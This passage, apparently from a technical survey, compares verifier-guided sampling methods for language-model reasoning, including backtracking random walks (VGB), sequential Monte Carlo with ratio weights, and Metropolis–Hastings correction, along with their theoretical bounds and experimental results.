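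The gain was smaller on 10,000 new prefixes of the same unusual kind. Backtracking reduced the number of errors from 240 to 179 with nucleus sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens, and from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling. When Botta and colleagues rewrote the deleted tokens with nucleus sampling instead of greedily choosing the most likely ones, the number of errors rose from 179 to 246. The greedy rewriting, which is the part of the method that has no counterpart in rejection sampling, therefore accounts for the whole improvement over nucleus sampling in this test.

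The algorithm had used up its quota in all 225 of the remaining errors examined, so even a perfect verifier could not have prevented them.

The second test used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model for programming. Each of 100 prompts contained a Python function that appends an item to a list and a request for eight test cases. The score is the number of distinct correct tests divided by the 800 requested.

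| Method | Score | Standard error | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling | 0.660 | 0.042 | 38,231 |
| Best of 2 candidates per line | 0.684 | 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Best of 8 candidates per line | 0.559 | 0.038 | 122,933 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 | 0.027 | – |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 | 39,443 |
| Backtracking, perfect verifier | 0.719 | 0.022 | – |

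Backtracking has the highest score of the practical methods and uses only 3% more tokens than ordinary sampling. But its gain of 0.054 is not much larger than the baseline's standard error. The evidence is stronger for prompts with misleading function names, such as a function called "add" that appends to a list. On these prompts, ordinary sampling fell to 0.606 while backtracking stayed at 0.710.

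More backtracking did not help. Raising the deletion length from 4 to 10 lowered the score to 0.622, and a quota of 10 did no better than a quota of 4, even with the perfect verifier. Botta and colleagues suggest that each rewrite gives the model another chance to make a mistake. They chose the quota, the deletion length and the rejection threshold by experiment, and the method does not determine the right values.

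### A random walk on prefixes

Rohatgi and colleagues replace these settings with a rule for deleting steps at random. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats the possible prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, each added step is a branch, and the finished chains are the leaves. The algorithm can move down the tree by adding a step or back up by deleting one.

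From a prefix $s_{\le t}$, the walk chooses between deleting the last step and adding a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{delete } s_t:\ \ \hat V(x, s_{\le t}), \qquad\quad \text{add } s_{t+1}:\ \ p(s_{t+1} \mid x, s_{\le t})\;\hat V(x, s_{\le t+1}).$$

Here $\hat V$ is an estimate of the value function. For a finished chain, it is the true final weight $\tau(S)$ if that is available. The walk has no step to delete at the root, and from a finished chain it can only delete the last step. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that prevents it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths.

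The weights for adding a step are the same as in step-by-step rejection with $\hat V$; the only change is the option to delete. The combined weight of all the additions is the average estimated value of the next prefix. If $\hat V$ is exact, this average equals the value of the current prefix, and the walk is equally likely to add or delete a step. If the current prefix has twice the estimated value of its average extension, the walk deletes the last step two times out of three. It therefore tends to leave prefixes whose estimated value is higher than that of their continuations. The method doesn't need a deletion length or a quota.

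The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to sample uniformly from the solutions to a problem such as satisfiability, where one sets variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Given the exact number of solutions that remain after each choice, one can set the variables one at a time, choosing each value with probability proportional to its count. With only approximate counts, the errors compound with each variable. Sinclair and Jerrum showed that a walk that can also unset variables avoids this compounding, even if the counts are quite inaccurate. In the terms used here, their base model is uniform, the final weight is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, and the count serves as the value function.

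### Why finished chains have the right proportions

Rohatgi and colleagues design the walk so that finished chains appear in exactly the target proportions in the long run, even if $\hat V$ is wrong everywhere else in the tree. A short proof assigns a weight to every edge of the tree. Let the edge between $s_{\le t}$ and its parent have the weight

$$w(s_{\le t}) = p(s_{\le t} \mid x)\;\hat V(x, s_{\le t}).$$

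Multiplying all the move weights at the prefix $s_{\le t}$ by $p(s_{\le t} \mid x)$ does not change the move probabilities. The weight for deleting a step becomes $w(s_{\le t})$. The weight for adding $s_{t+1}$ becomes $w(s_{\le t+1})$, because the probability of the prefix times the probability of the next step is the probability of the longer prefix. The walk therefore chooses among the edges at its current position in proportion to their weights.

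Let $W(v)$ be the total weight of the edges at a position $v$. Suppose the walk is at each position with probability proportional to $W(v)$. The probability that it is at $v$ and takes a given edge of weight $w$ is then proportional to

$$W(v) \times \frac{w}{W(v)} = w.$$

This quantity is the same from either end of the edge, so equal amounts of probability flow in both directions. The distribution proportional to $W(v)$ is therefore stationary, and the walk converges to it if it can reach the rest of the tree from its starting point.

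A finished chain $S$ has only one edge, which leads to its parent and has weight $p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)$. In the long run, the probability of being at $S$ is therefore proportional to the chain-level target. This weight does not depend on the values inside the tree, which affect only how long the walk spends on unfinished prefixes and how fast it converges. Those values must be positive along every chain with positive weight, because otherwise the walk could not reach the chain. The argument also works for chains of different lengths.

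The two-step example shows the effect of inaccurate value estimates. Suppose $\hat V$ is the first-step score, which is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, while the true values are 0.09 for A and 0.48 for B.

| Edge | Weight with step scores as $\hat V$ | Weight with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Root to A | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| Root to B | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| A to its finished chain | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| B to its finished chain | 0.240 | 0.240 |

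In both columns, A has 0.045 of the 0.285 for finished chains, which is the correct 15.8%. With the step scores, the walk gets this share by deleting A ten times out of eleven after reaching it, because good continuations are rare. The bad values make the walk less efficient, so it is at a finished chain 14% of the time, compared with 25% if the values are exact.

This property requires the true final weight. If $\tau$ is the product of the step scores, or a power of that product, anyone can calculate it once the chain is complete. VGB could therefore sample the target of Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency even for $\alpha$ above 1, where that method's step weights approximate a different quantity. If $\tau$ represents whether the answer is actually correct, it is usually unknown when the model answers a question, so the walk converges to the target defined by the estimated final weights.

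### How long the walk takes

Being right in the long run is of little use if the long run is too long. The first theorem from Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that every estimated value is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true one and that the final weights are exact. After about

$$T^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

moves, apart from logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished chain with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$. Given that it is, its distribution is within a total variation distance of $\delta$ from the target.

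The factor $T^2$ comes from the random changes in length. With exact values, the prefix is equally likely to grow or shrink, and such a walk needs about $T^2$ moves to cover a distance of $T$. For a chain of 20 steps, the walk takes 400 moves on average to finish its first chain, not counting moves that leave it in place. The total is about $T^3$ moves, because most runs end on an unfinished prefix and must be restarted. Making the walk stay longer at finished chains reduces the total to about $T^2$.

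Each move also takes computation. The algorithm cannot list every possible reasoning step, so it chooses one by rejection sampling. The number of proposals this takes is roughly proportional to the step coverage and does not depend on the chain coverage, which can grow exponentially with length. If the values are off by a factor of two, $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ is 16, however long the chain is. In step-by-step sampling, however, errors of this size can compound with each step, as they do with the approximate counts in Sinclair and Jerrum's problem.

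A trained verifier is unlikely to be accurate for every prefix. The second theorem therefore needs only an average condition. For prefixes of chains drawn from the target, the averages of both $\hat V/V^*$ and $V^*/\hat V$ must be at most $1+\varepsilon$. The final weights no longer have to be exact. In return, the guarantee is much weaker. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a chain drawn from the target is at most

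$$\frac{48\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\delta}$$

times less likely under VGB than under the target. This ensures that VGB does not miss much of the target, but its distribution can still be far away. For $T = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is 38,400. The theorem allows about $T^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$ moves, which is two trillion for the same numbers. Rohatgi and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the dependence on length.

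Even the average condition is stricter than a small squared error, the usual training loss for a value function. The condition concerns ratios, and an estimate of 0.0001 for a true value of 0.01 has a tiny squared error but is off by a factor of 100. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small mean squared error in $\log \hat V$ is not enough either, for any algorithm that lacks the true final weights. If every error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the base model's overall success rate and that rate is known, adding $\varepsilon$ times the rate to every estimate makes the estimates satisfy the average condition, with $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

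### What the experiments measured

The experiments use a simpler program than the theorems do. It saves time by returning the first finished chain that the walk reaches, but the proof doesn't cover stopping there, and Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that doing so can bias the output.

The two-step example shows how large this bias can be. With the step scores as values, the walk goes from the root to A 60% of the time and then finishes with probability 1/11. It goes to B 40% of the time and then finishes with probability 4/9. The first finished chain therefore starts with A 23% of the time, compared with the correct 15.8% and the 60% given by step-by-step acceptance. With exact values, stopping early causes no bias, because the chance of finishing then depends only on the length of the prefix.

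One experiment simulates a verifier that detects a mistake only after the next step. The output consists of 8 to 10 blocks of binary digits. In each block, the digits before the last must have an even sum, and the last digit shows whether they do. A small neural network quickly learned to read the last digit but took much longer to learn the sum. Until it did, step-by-step sampling could get each block right only by chance, so its probability of producing a valid output ranged from 1 in 256 with 8 blocks to 1 in 1,024 with 10. VGB deleted the bad digits and tried again. It found valid outputs faster than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks.

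Rohatgi and colleagues also used bracket strings, with code from Botta and colleagues. For one difficult prefix, they trained a value function on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 samples with each method, without using the true final weights.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step rejection | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
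| Best of 8 candidates per token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Choosing the best candidate at each token gives slightly higher accuracy than VGB but produces only 18 different correct strings, while VGB keeps the variety of step-by-step rejection. The momentum version of VGB, based on work by Hayes and Sinclair, tends to keep moving in the same direction instead of choosing afresh at every move, which makes it five times faster here.

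A second comparison, on 12 difficult prefixes, used the true final check, so every output was valid. Rohatgi and colleagues measured how far the distribution of opening-bracket positions was from the target distribution. VGB had lower error than step-by-step rejection on all 12 prefixes, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. Momentum did only about as well as step-by-step rejection.

However, generating whole strings until a valid one appears gives exact samples from the target. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. On these 17-token outputs, VGB saves about a third of the steps, but its samples are not exact. According to the theory, the saving should grow quickly with length, but the outputs are too short to show it.

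Two tests used a small Qwen language model with outputs of 32 tokens. When the model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than step-by-step rejection did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. Two other measures showed no clear difference.

The other test reused the earlier task of writing a sentence without the letter "e", with no trained value function. Rohatgi and colleagues set $\hat V$ to 0 for any prefix that contained an "e" and to $c^{\,T-t}$ otherwise, for a constant $c$ between 0.1 and 0.5. If the model gives tokens without an "e" a total probability of $b$, the walk deletes the last token with probability $c/(c+b)$. For $c = 0.5$, this is 36% when $b$ is 0.9 and 83% when $b$ is 0.1, so the walk is more likely to back out of a prefix when allowed tokens are improbable. In pairwise comparisons, a language model judged VGB's sentences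 more coherent than those from ordinary token blocking, for a wide range of $c$.

The benefit also depends on the verifier's input. In the Python test, the value function's input was the average of the model's internal states over all the tokens so far. When Rohatgi and colleagues gave it only the state at the last token, VGB was no longer more accurate than step-by-step rejection. None of their experiments involves mathematical reasoning, where each step is much longer and each move takes more computation.

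### Correcting any position

VGB can only delete steps from the end. If only the third of 20 steps is wrong, it has to remove the 17 good steps after it first. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for masked diffusion models, which are language models that start with every position hidden and fill in tokens in any order. The walk can therefore hide any token again and leave the rest in place.

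The proof by edge weights still works with small changes. A finished sequence of $n$ tokens now has $n$ edges, one for each token that the walk could hide. Jeon and colleagues give each edge the weight $p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)$, so the edge weights of every finished sequence sum to $n$ times its target weight, and the proportions are again correct.

In a second change, Jeon and colleagues divide the edge weights by a factor that depends on the number of filled positions. With 20 positions, there are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 are filled but only 20 ways to choose 19. Without this correction, the walk would spend nearly all its time on half-filled sequences, and they prove that it would converge exponentially slowly.

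They also add a parameter $\lambda$ that makes the walk more likely to hide a token if the remaining sequence has a higher estimated value. With $\lambda = 0$, it chooses the token to hide at random. Their bound on the number of moves is again quadratic in length, but it includes the factor $(v_{\max}/v_{\min})^{2\lambda}$, where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest estimated values of unfinished sequences. This factor can be very large because the value of the fully hidden sequence is the base model's success rate, while a nearly finished sequence may be almost certain to succeed. If the success rate is 1% and $\lambda = 1$, the factor is about 10,000, whereas rejecting whole outputs takes about 100 attempts. The walk may be much faster than its bound, but the bound is good evidence that the walk is efficient only when $\lambda$ is close to zero.

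Jeon and colleagues compared the methods on several design problems, giving each method a budget equal to generating 16 complete outputs. The table shows the percentage of outputs that met each task's criterion. For molecules and DNA, the criterion was a score that only the top 5% of the base model's outputs reach.

| Task | Base model | Best of 16 | VGB | VGB with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
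| Sudoku | 92.9 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Drug-like molecules | 3.2 | 41.0 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DNA sequences | 4.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 70.5 |
| Protein structure | 8.7 | 73.7 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

VGB with momentum does best on every task, but plain VGB beats best-of-16 only on molecules. These results measure how often a method finds a high-scoring output. They don't measure how closely its outputs follow the target distribution, and momentum did worse at that in the bracket experiment. Momentum is faster partly because it wastes fewer moves going back and forth. Jeon and colleagues prove that it reduces the average time to the first finished output from order $n^2$ to order $n$ if the values are accurate to within a factor of about $1 + 1/n$.

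Being able to correct any position matters most for repairing a finished output. The new walk repaired 99.4% of invalid bracket strings with an average of 30 moves, while the left-to-right version repaired 25.6% and used 128 moves.

### When any solution will do

Deleting accepted steps may be unnecessary for someone who needs one correct answer and does not care which distribution it comes from. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) ask how to reach a solution with the fewest generated steps on average. Their algorithm can continue from any prefix it has generated. Let $O(y)$ be the average number of further steps that the best possible strategy needs from prefix $y$.

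The optimal algorithm keeps one current prefix and generates a possible next step from it. If the longer prefix has a lower $O$, it becomes the current prefix. Otherwise the algorithm discards the new step and tries again. The explored part of the tree is a single path with discarded steps branching off it, which explains the name.

The proof relies on the fact that having more prefixes to choose from never makes the best available plan worse. Suppose the algorithm generates a new prefix, and the best plan is then to go back to an older one. The algorithm could already have followed that plan before generating the new prefix. By induction, there is always an optimal strategy that never returns to a prefix it has moved on from.

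Azarmehr and colleagues' procedure is thus much like the LATTS loop with a hard threshold and no trial limit, except that the score has to measure the remaining work instead of the correctness of the step. In the two-step example, if any chain with the good second step counts as a solution, $O$ is 10 after A and 1.25 after B. The best strategy discards A every time and needs 3.25 steps on average, compared with 6.6 if it accepts whichever opening comes first. It never produces a chain that starts with A, although such chains make up 15.8% of the target. A sampler has to go back to earlier choices because it must produce the solutions that take more steps to reach in their correct proportion.

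The optimality result assumes that $O$ is known exactly. Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that a similar algorithm remains efficient with noisy estimates, provided it can get repeated, independent estimates for the same prefix. If an adversary chooses the errors, even small relative errors can rule out an efficient algorithm. A trained verifier normally gives the same prefix the same score every time, so repeated queries would not average out its errors. VGB can tolerate such fixed errors, though its theorem concerns the value function rather than $O$.

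In practice, Azarmehr and colleagues use a more robust variant of the algorithm. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. It solved 81% of the puzzles with 15,300 tokens on average, counting the better of two runs. Tree-of-Thoughts, a search method that keeps the five best partial solutions at each stage, solved 74% with 19,200 tokens.

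## Resampling among many partial chains

Particle methods extend many partial chains, called particles, in parallel. After each step, they drop the poor ones and replace them with copies of the good ones. Unlike VGB, which follows a single chain and backtracks to correct a bad choice, they never go back. The standard version is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also known as particle filtering, which engineers have long used for tasks such as estimating a robot's position from its sensor readings.

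### One round with four particles

SMC starts with $N$ copies of the empty prefix and repeats three operations:

1. The base model adds one step to every particle.
2. The program gives each particle the weight $w = \hat V(\text{new prefix})/\hat V(\text{old prefix})$.
3. It draws $N$ particles from this set with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. The next round starts from these.

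After the last step, the program returns one finished chain, again chosen in proportion to the weights. One round with four particles might look like this:

| Particle | Old value | New value | Weight | Share of the draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.6 |

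The latest step in particle 2 is probably wrong, and resampling removes the particle 81% of the time. A typical result is one copy of particle 1, two of particle 3 and one of particle 4. The base model then writes a new step for each copy separately, so the two copies of particle 3 can continue with different steps.

The draw itself adds noise. Even if all four weights were equal, each particle would have a 32% chance of disappearing. Systematic resampling avoids most of this noise by laying the shares end to end along a line and picking particles at $N$ evenly spaced points, with one random number shifting them all. Particle 3 then gets exactly two copies, and particle 1 gets one or two. Some programs also skip the draw while the weights are fairly even, and keep each particle's weight for the next step. They measure evenness by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of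 the squared shares. Here it is 2.7 out of a possible 4.

### Why the weight is a ratio

Each round has its own target, a distribution over prefixes of the current length:

$$\hat q_t(s_{\le t} \mid x) \;\propto\; p(s_{\le t} \mid x)\,\hat V(x, s_{\le t}).$$

Suppose the particles follow the previous round's target. After the base model adds a step, each new prefix appears with probability proportional to $p(s_{\le t} \mid x)\,\hat V(x, s_{<t})$. Multiplying by the ratio replaces the old value with the new one and gives the current round's target. This is why particle 3 gets more copies than particle 1, even though particle 3's new value is lower. Earlier rounds already favoured particle 1 for its old value of 0.50, and weighting by the full 0.60 would count that value twice.

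Along a whole chain, the ratios cancel in pairs:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat V(x, s_{\le t})}{\hat V(x, s_{<t})} = \frac{\tau(S)}{\hat V(x)}.$$

Here the value of a finished chain is its true final weight $\tau(S)$, and $\hat V(x)$ is the value of the empty prefix. With enough particles, finished chains therefore follow the chain-level target even if the intermediate values are wrong, as long as they are positive for every prefix that has positive probability under the target. If the values are exact, each intermediate target is the distribution of the first $t$ steps of a chain drawn from the final target. Zhao and colleagues proved this for their twist functions.

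If the program multiplied the raw values instead, it would count the same chance of success again at every step, and longer chains would lose weight. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested this by weighting votes for the final answer in several ways. Multiplying the values did badly in every setting, which they attribute to the bias towards short solutions.

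Step-correctness scores, by contrast, can serve directly as weights. If we take the value of a prefix to be the product of its scores so far, the ratio of new to old value is the newest score. Using these scores as weights removes most of the $1/Z$ bias of step-by-step acceptance. In the two-step example, step-by-step acceptance starts 60% of chains with A, while the correct share is 15.8%. SMC with the same scores gets 17.9% with four particles and 16.4% with 32. When a second step fails, SMC chooses among the surviving particles, most of which start with B, instead of retrying the step. With four particles, all the chains fail in about one run in five, and the program has to start again.

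### How many particles the guarantee asks for

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Noah Golowich and colleagues bound the error that remains with a finite number of particles. The bound depends on the step coverage $C_{\text{step}}$ and on the chi-squared divergence between the true prefix target $q_t$, which uses $V^*$, and the estimated one:

$$\chi^2(q_t \,\|\, \hat q_t) = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\frac{q_t}{\hat q_t}\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V^*}\right] \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\frac{V^*}{\hat V}\right] - 1.$$

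Doubling every value leaves this at zero, since only the relative values matter. If the values are twice too high for half of the prefixes and twice too low for the rest, each average is 1.25 and the divergence is 0.56. Let $D$ be the largest divergence at any prefix length. Then the total variation distance between SMC's output and the chain-level target satisfies

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le T\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,(D+1)}{N}}.$$

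For a chain of 20 steps with a step coverage of 2 and a perfect verifier, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires $20\sqrt{2/N} \le 0.1$, or at least 80,000 particles. The proof drops a factor of one half, and restoring it reduces this to 20,000. Practical systems often use 32 particles, for which the original bound is 5. That is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

The bound is more informative about how errors accumulate. The verifier whose values are off by a factor of two raises the requirement from 80,000 particles to 125,000, a 56% increase that is the same for chains of any length. VGB's guarantee under an average-case condition allowed two trillion moves for a 20-step chain when the average ratios were at most 2. Under the same condition and with a step coverage of 2, SMC needs at most 320,000 particles, or 6.4 million generated steps, and it comes within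 0.1 of the target, which VGB's theorem doesn't guarantee. SMC can also generate all of its particles in parallel, but its theorem requires the true final weights, which VGB's average-case theorem does not.

A single rare prefix can make $D$ very large if the verifier assigns it almost no value when its true value is high. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that replaces the divergence with the probability of such prefixes under the target, and using more particles does not reduce that part of the error.

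### Interference between particles

With a perfect verifier, step-by-step rejection samples exactly from the target using a single chain, whereas SMC is only approximate with any finite number of particles. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* shows why with an example in which the base model writes each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every 1 doubles the value of the string, so each digit is 1 with probability 2/3 under the target.

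Suppose SMC has two particles. Both write 1 a quarter of the time, and the program must then keep a 1. Half of the time they write one of each, and the program keeps the 1 with probability 2/3. In the remaining quarter both write 0. The overall probability of a 1 is $1/4 + 1/3$, or 58%, instead of 67%. The error comes from dividing each weight by the total. When several particles have high weights at once, the total is larger, so a good step gains less than it should.

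With $N$ particles, the shortfall is about $0.15/N$ per digit. It affects every digit, so $N$ must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ to keep the whole string equally close to the target. But for 20 digits, six particles are enough for a distance of 0.1, and 32 reduce it to about 0.02. The general bound calls for 80,000 in the same case. Golowich and colleagues do not resolve this gap, so we cannot tell from the theory whether 32 particles are too few for an ordinary problem.

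They remove the interference by adding rejection to each step. The program picks a random particle from the previous round, adds a step and accepts the result with probability

$$\frac{\hat V(\text{new prefix})}{\eta\,\hat V(\text{old prefix})},$$

where $\eta$ is at least as large as the largest possible ratio. It repeats this until it has $N$ new particles. Whether it accepts a candidate no longer depends on the others. In the digit example, $\eta = 2$ means accepting every 1 and half of the 0s, which gives the correct 2/3 for any $N$. With one particle, the method is the same as step-by-step rejection.

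The new bound is $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_t \sqrt{\chi^2(q_t \| \hat q_t)}$, which is zero for a perfect verifier. If half the verifier's values are too high by a factor of 1.05 and the rest are too low by the same factor, fewer than 100 particles guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 20 steps. Ordinary SMC's guarantee still requires about 80,000.

Rejection helps less when the verifier is poor. If its values are off by a factor of two, the new bound requires about 22,500 particles. But an estimated value may now rise by up to a factor of eight in one step, so each particle can take around eight proposals. The total is then about 180,000 proposals per step, more than the 125,000 that ordinary SMC would need.

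There is also a way to correct the interference afterwards. Take the average weight in each round and multiply these averages over the whole run. Golowich and colleagues prove that if each run counts in proportion to this product, the results match the target exactly on average, for any number of particles. In the two-particle example, the average weight is 2 when both particles write 1, 1.5 when they differ and 1 when both write 0. Weighting the three cases accordingly gives

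$$\frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1.5 \cdot \tfrac23}{\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1.5 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1} = \frac{1}{1.5} = \frac23.$$

A program can do this by accepting a finished run with probability proportional to the product and otherwise starting again. The probability must be capped at 1, which introduces a small error. If all the estimated values are within a constant factor of the true ones, this error falls exponentially as $N$ grows, whereas the error bound for ordinary SMC falls as $1/\sqrt N$.

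### When the verifier reacts too late

Both versions of SMC choose which particles to keep before they see any later scores. Golowich and colleagues prove that every particle method with this restriction can fail on long chains if it has no more than about

$$\frac{\log T}{4 \log\log T}$$

particles. This holds even if the step coverage is 2 and every estimated value is within a factor of about 20 of the true one. In the cases they construct, some set of outcomes has at least half of the probability under the target, but the method produces it with a probability below $T^{-1/5}$.

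The construction uses a verifier whose scores reflect a digit only some time after the model writes it. A method with one particle therefore has to guess the digit. A method with two particles can keep both options, but another delayed choice comes up before the scores reflect the first digit, and each option has only one particle to handle it. With enough of these nested choices, any fixed number of particles is too few.

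The formula grows so slowly with chain length that it sets no practical limit. For a chain of a million steps, it gives 1.3 particles. It is of theoretical interest because no constant number of particles is enough for all lengths when the verifier is imperfect, whereas one is enough with a perfect verifier.

The theorem does not cover VGB because a low score later on can make it return to an earlier choice. Golowich and colleagues still connect VGB closely to SMC through a variant of SMC in which each particle has a random number of children, independently of the other particles. If the two methods share their random numbers in the right way, this variant visits exactly the same prefixes as VGB, the same number of times. The variant has no upper limit on the number of particles.

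### Experiments with a known target

It is hard to measure how close a sampler comes to a target that nobody can sample from. Golowich and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having one language model respond to two prompts. The base distribution is the model's output for the first prompt, and the target is its output for the second. The final weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\tau(S) = \frac{\Pr(S \mid \text{second prompt})}{\Pr(S \mid \text{first prompt})}.$$

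The true value of a prefix is the same ratio computed for that prefix, so finding it requires no training. Sampling from the target is also easy, since it only requires giving the model the second prompt.

All the experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and treated each token as a step. To measure the error, the researchers compared SMC's outputs with true target samples by their average log probability under each of the two prompts. Different distributions can have the same averages, so a small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than a small total variation distance.

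One experiment varied the accuracy of the values. The base model and the target had the same prompt, a request for a short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. Ignoring the verifier would therefore have given exact samples. The researchers made 50 misleading verifiers, each of which favoured a different style at first, such as a news article, and became accurate by the last of the 64 tokens. They ran SMC 200 times for each verifier, with 32 particles. The error was larger for verifiers whose prefix target was further from the true one at token 32, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers measured this distance by KL divergence because estimates of the chi-squared divergence were too noisy.

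Another experiment used exact values and varied the target prompt. It again used 32 particles, but the outputs were 32 tokens long. The error rose with the target's KL divergence from the base model, which is a proxy for step coverage.

The third experiment compared methods on 50 sets of prompts, using 2 to 128 particles. SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew, and it was consistently lower than the error from step-by-step sampling with the same values or from picking the best of $N$ complete outputs.

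The chi-squared divergences in these tests were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no useful bound for any test. The results still support the theory in a weaker sense, because the quantities in the bound predicted which cases would have large errors.

### Accepting or rejecting whole chains

Zhu and Lu use the averages from each step to correct single chains. Their method is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps one current sample, repeatedly proposes a replacement, and accepts or rejects it using a rule that makes the samples follow the target distribution in the long run.

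To propose a chain, the program draws $m$ candidates for each step from the base model and chooses one with probability proportional to its estimated value. It also records $\bar Z_t$, the average value of the $m$ candidates. When the chain $S$ is complete, the program computes

$$R(S) = \bar Z_1 \prod_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\bar Z_t}{\hat V(x, s_{<t})}.$$

The new chain replaces the current one with probability $\min\big(1,\, R(\text{new})/R(\text{current})\big)$. After a fixed number of proposals, the program returns the current chain.

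Each factor in the product compares the average value of a prefix's extensions with the value of the prefix. The difference is the Bellman error. With exact values and many candidates, this error is zero, so $R$ is the same for every chain and the program accepts every proposal. If the value of a prefix was too high, $R$ is low and the chain is less likely to replace another.

If the two-step example uses the step scores as values and the averages are exact, a finished chain has $R = 0.75 \times 0.09/0.9 = 0.075$ if it starts with A and $R = 0.75 \times 0.48/0.6 = 0.6$ if it starts with B. The program proposes A 60% of the time, but a proposed chain that starts with A replaces one that starts with B only one time in eight. The share starting with A falls from 60% to 39% after one further proposal and to 28% after two. After ten, it is within 0.1 percentage points of the correct 15.8%.

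The method works even when the averages are not exact. Zhu and Lu show that the acceptance rule is exact for the whole random procedure, including the choice of candidates, because $\bar Z_t$ comes from the same candidates as the chosen step. A small $m$ only slows the method down. Without the correction, a single chain's error can be as large as $2T$ times the Bellman error, and more computation does not reduce it.

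Zhu and Lu compare running times when the Bellman error is at most of order $1/T$. In the table, $d$ is the desired total variation distance and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. $L$ is the largest factor by which the estimated value can rise or fall in one step. The entries leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| SMC | $L^6\,T^2 / d$ |
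| Metropolis–Hastings correction | $L\,T^3 \log(1/\delta)\log(1/d)$ |
| VGB | $L\,T^3 \log(1/\delta)\log(1/d)$ |

SMC's running time grows more slowly with the length of the chain, so it suits long chains when a rough sample is good enough. The other two methods are better for high accuracy, because reducing $d$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies SMC's running time by 100 but only triples the factor $\log(1/d)$ in theirs. VGB needs a bound on $L$ in advance, but Zhu and Lu's Metropolis–Hastings method does not. VGB also has to make its moves one after another, whereas the proposals in Zhu and Lu's method do not depend on the current chain, so a program could generate them all at once.

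Zhu and Lu's particle bound for SMC is $L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}/(2d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest relative Bellman error. For 20 steps, $L = 2$, a perfect verifier and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 6,400 particles, far below the 80,000 of the other theorem. With a Bellman error of 5%, it rises to 1.7 million. The $L^6$ factor is a more serious problem for reasoning, because $L$ also limits how far a value can fall. A mistake that reduces the chance of success from 50% to 0.5% makes $L$ at least 100 and $L^6$ at least a trillion. The bound in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* limits only how fast the true value can rise.

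### Particle methods for mathematics and code

Feng and colleagues applied SMC to mathematics with ratio weights and a trained value function. The training needed only answer keys and the base model's own solutions. They also changed the weight to

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\hat V(\text{new prefix})}{\hat V(\text{old prefix})}}.$$

Suppose two prefixes have values of 0.04 and 0.64. Resampling by value favours the second by 16 to 1, so any later success from the first must get 16 times the weight to keep the target correct. A few heavy chains can then dominate the result. Resampling by the square root of the value reduces both factors to 4. Feng and colleagues prove that when the base model proposes the steps, this choice minimises the variance of the next round's weights. The square roots cancel along the chain, so the final target stays the same.

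They generated 240 solutions per problem, in separate batches of 40 particles, and resampled at most five times. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH500, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, ordinary samples | 52.8 |
| Best weighted vote, ordinary samples | 55.2 |
| Majority vote, SMC samples | 55.6 |
| Weighted vote, SMC samples | 60.8 |

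Better samples thus account for about three of the eight points gained over ordinary majority voting, and the weighted vote accounts for the other five. A second base model, Llemma-7B, improved from 41.2% to 46.4%.

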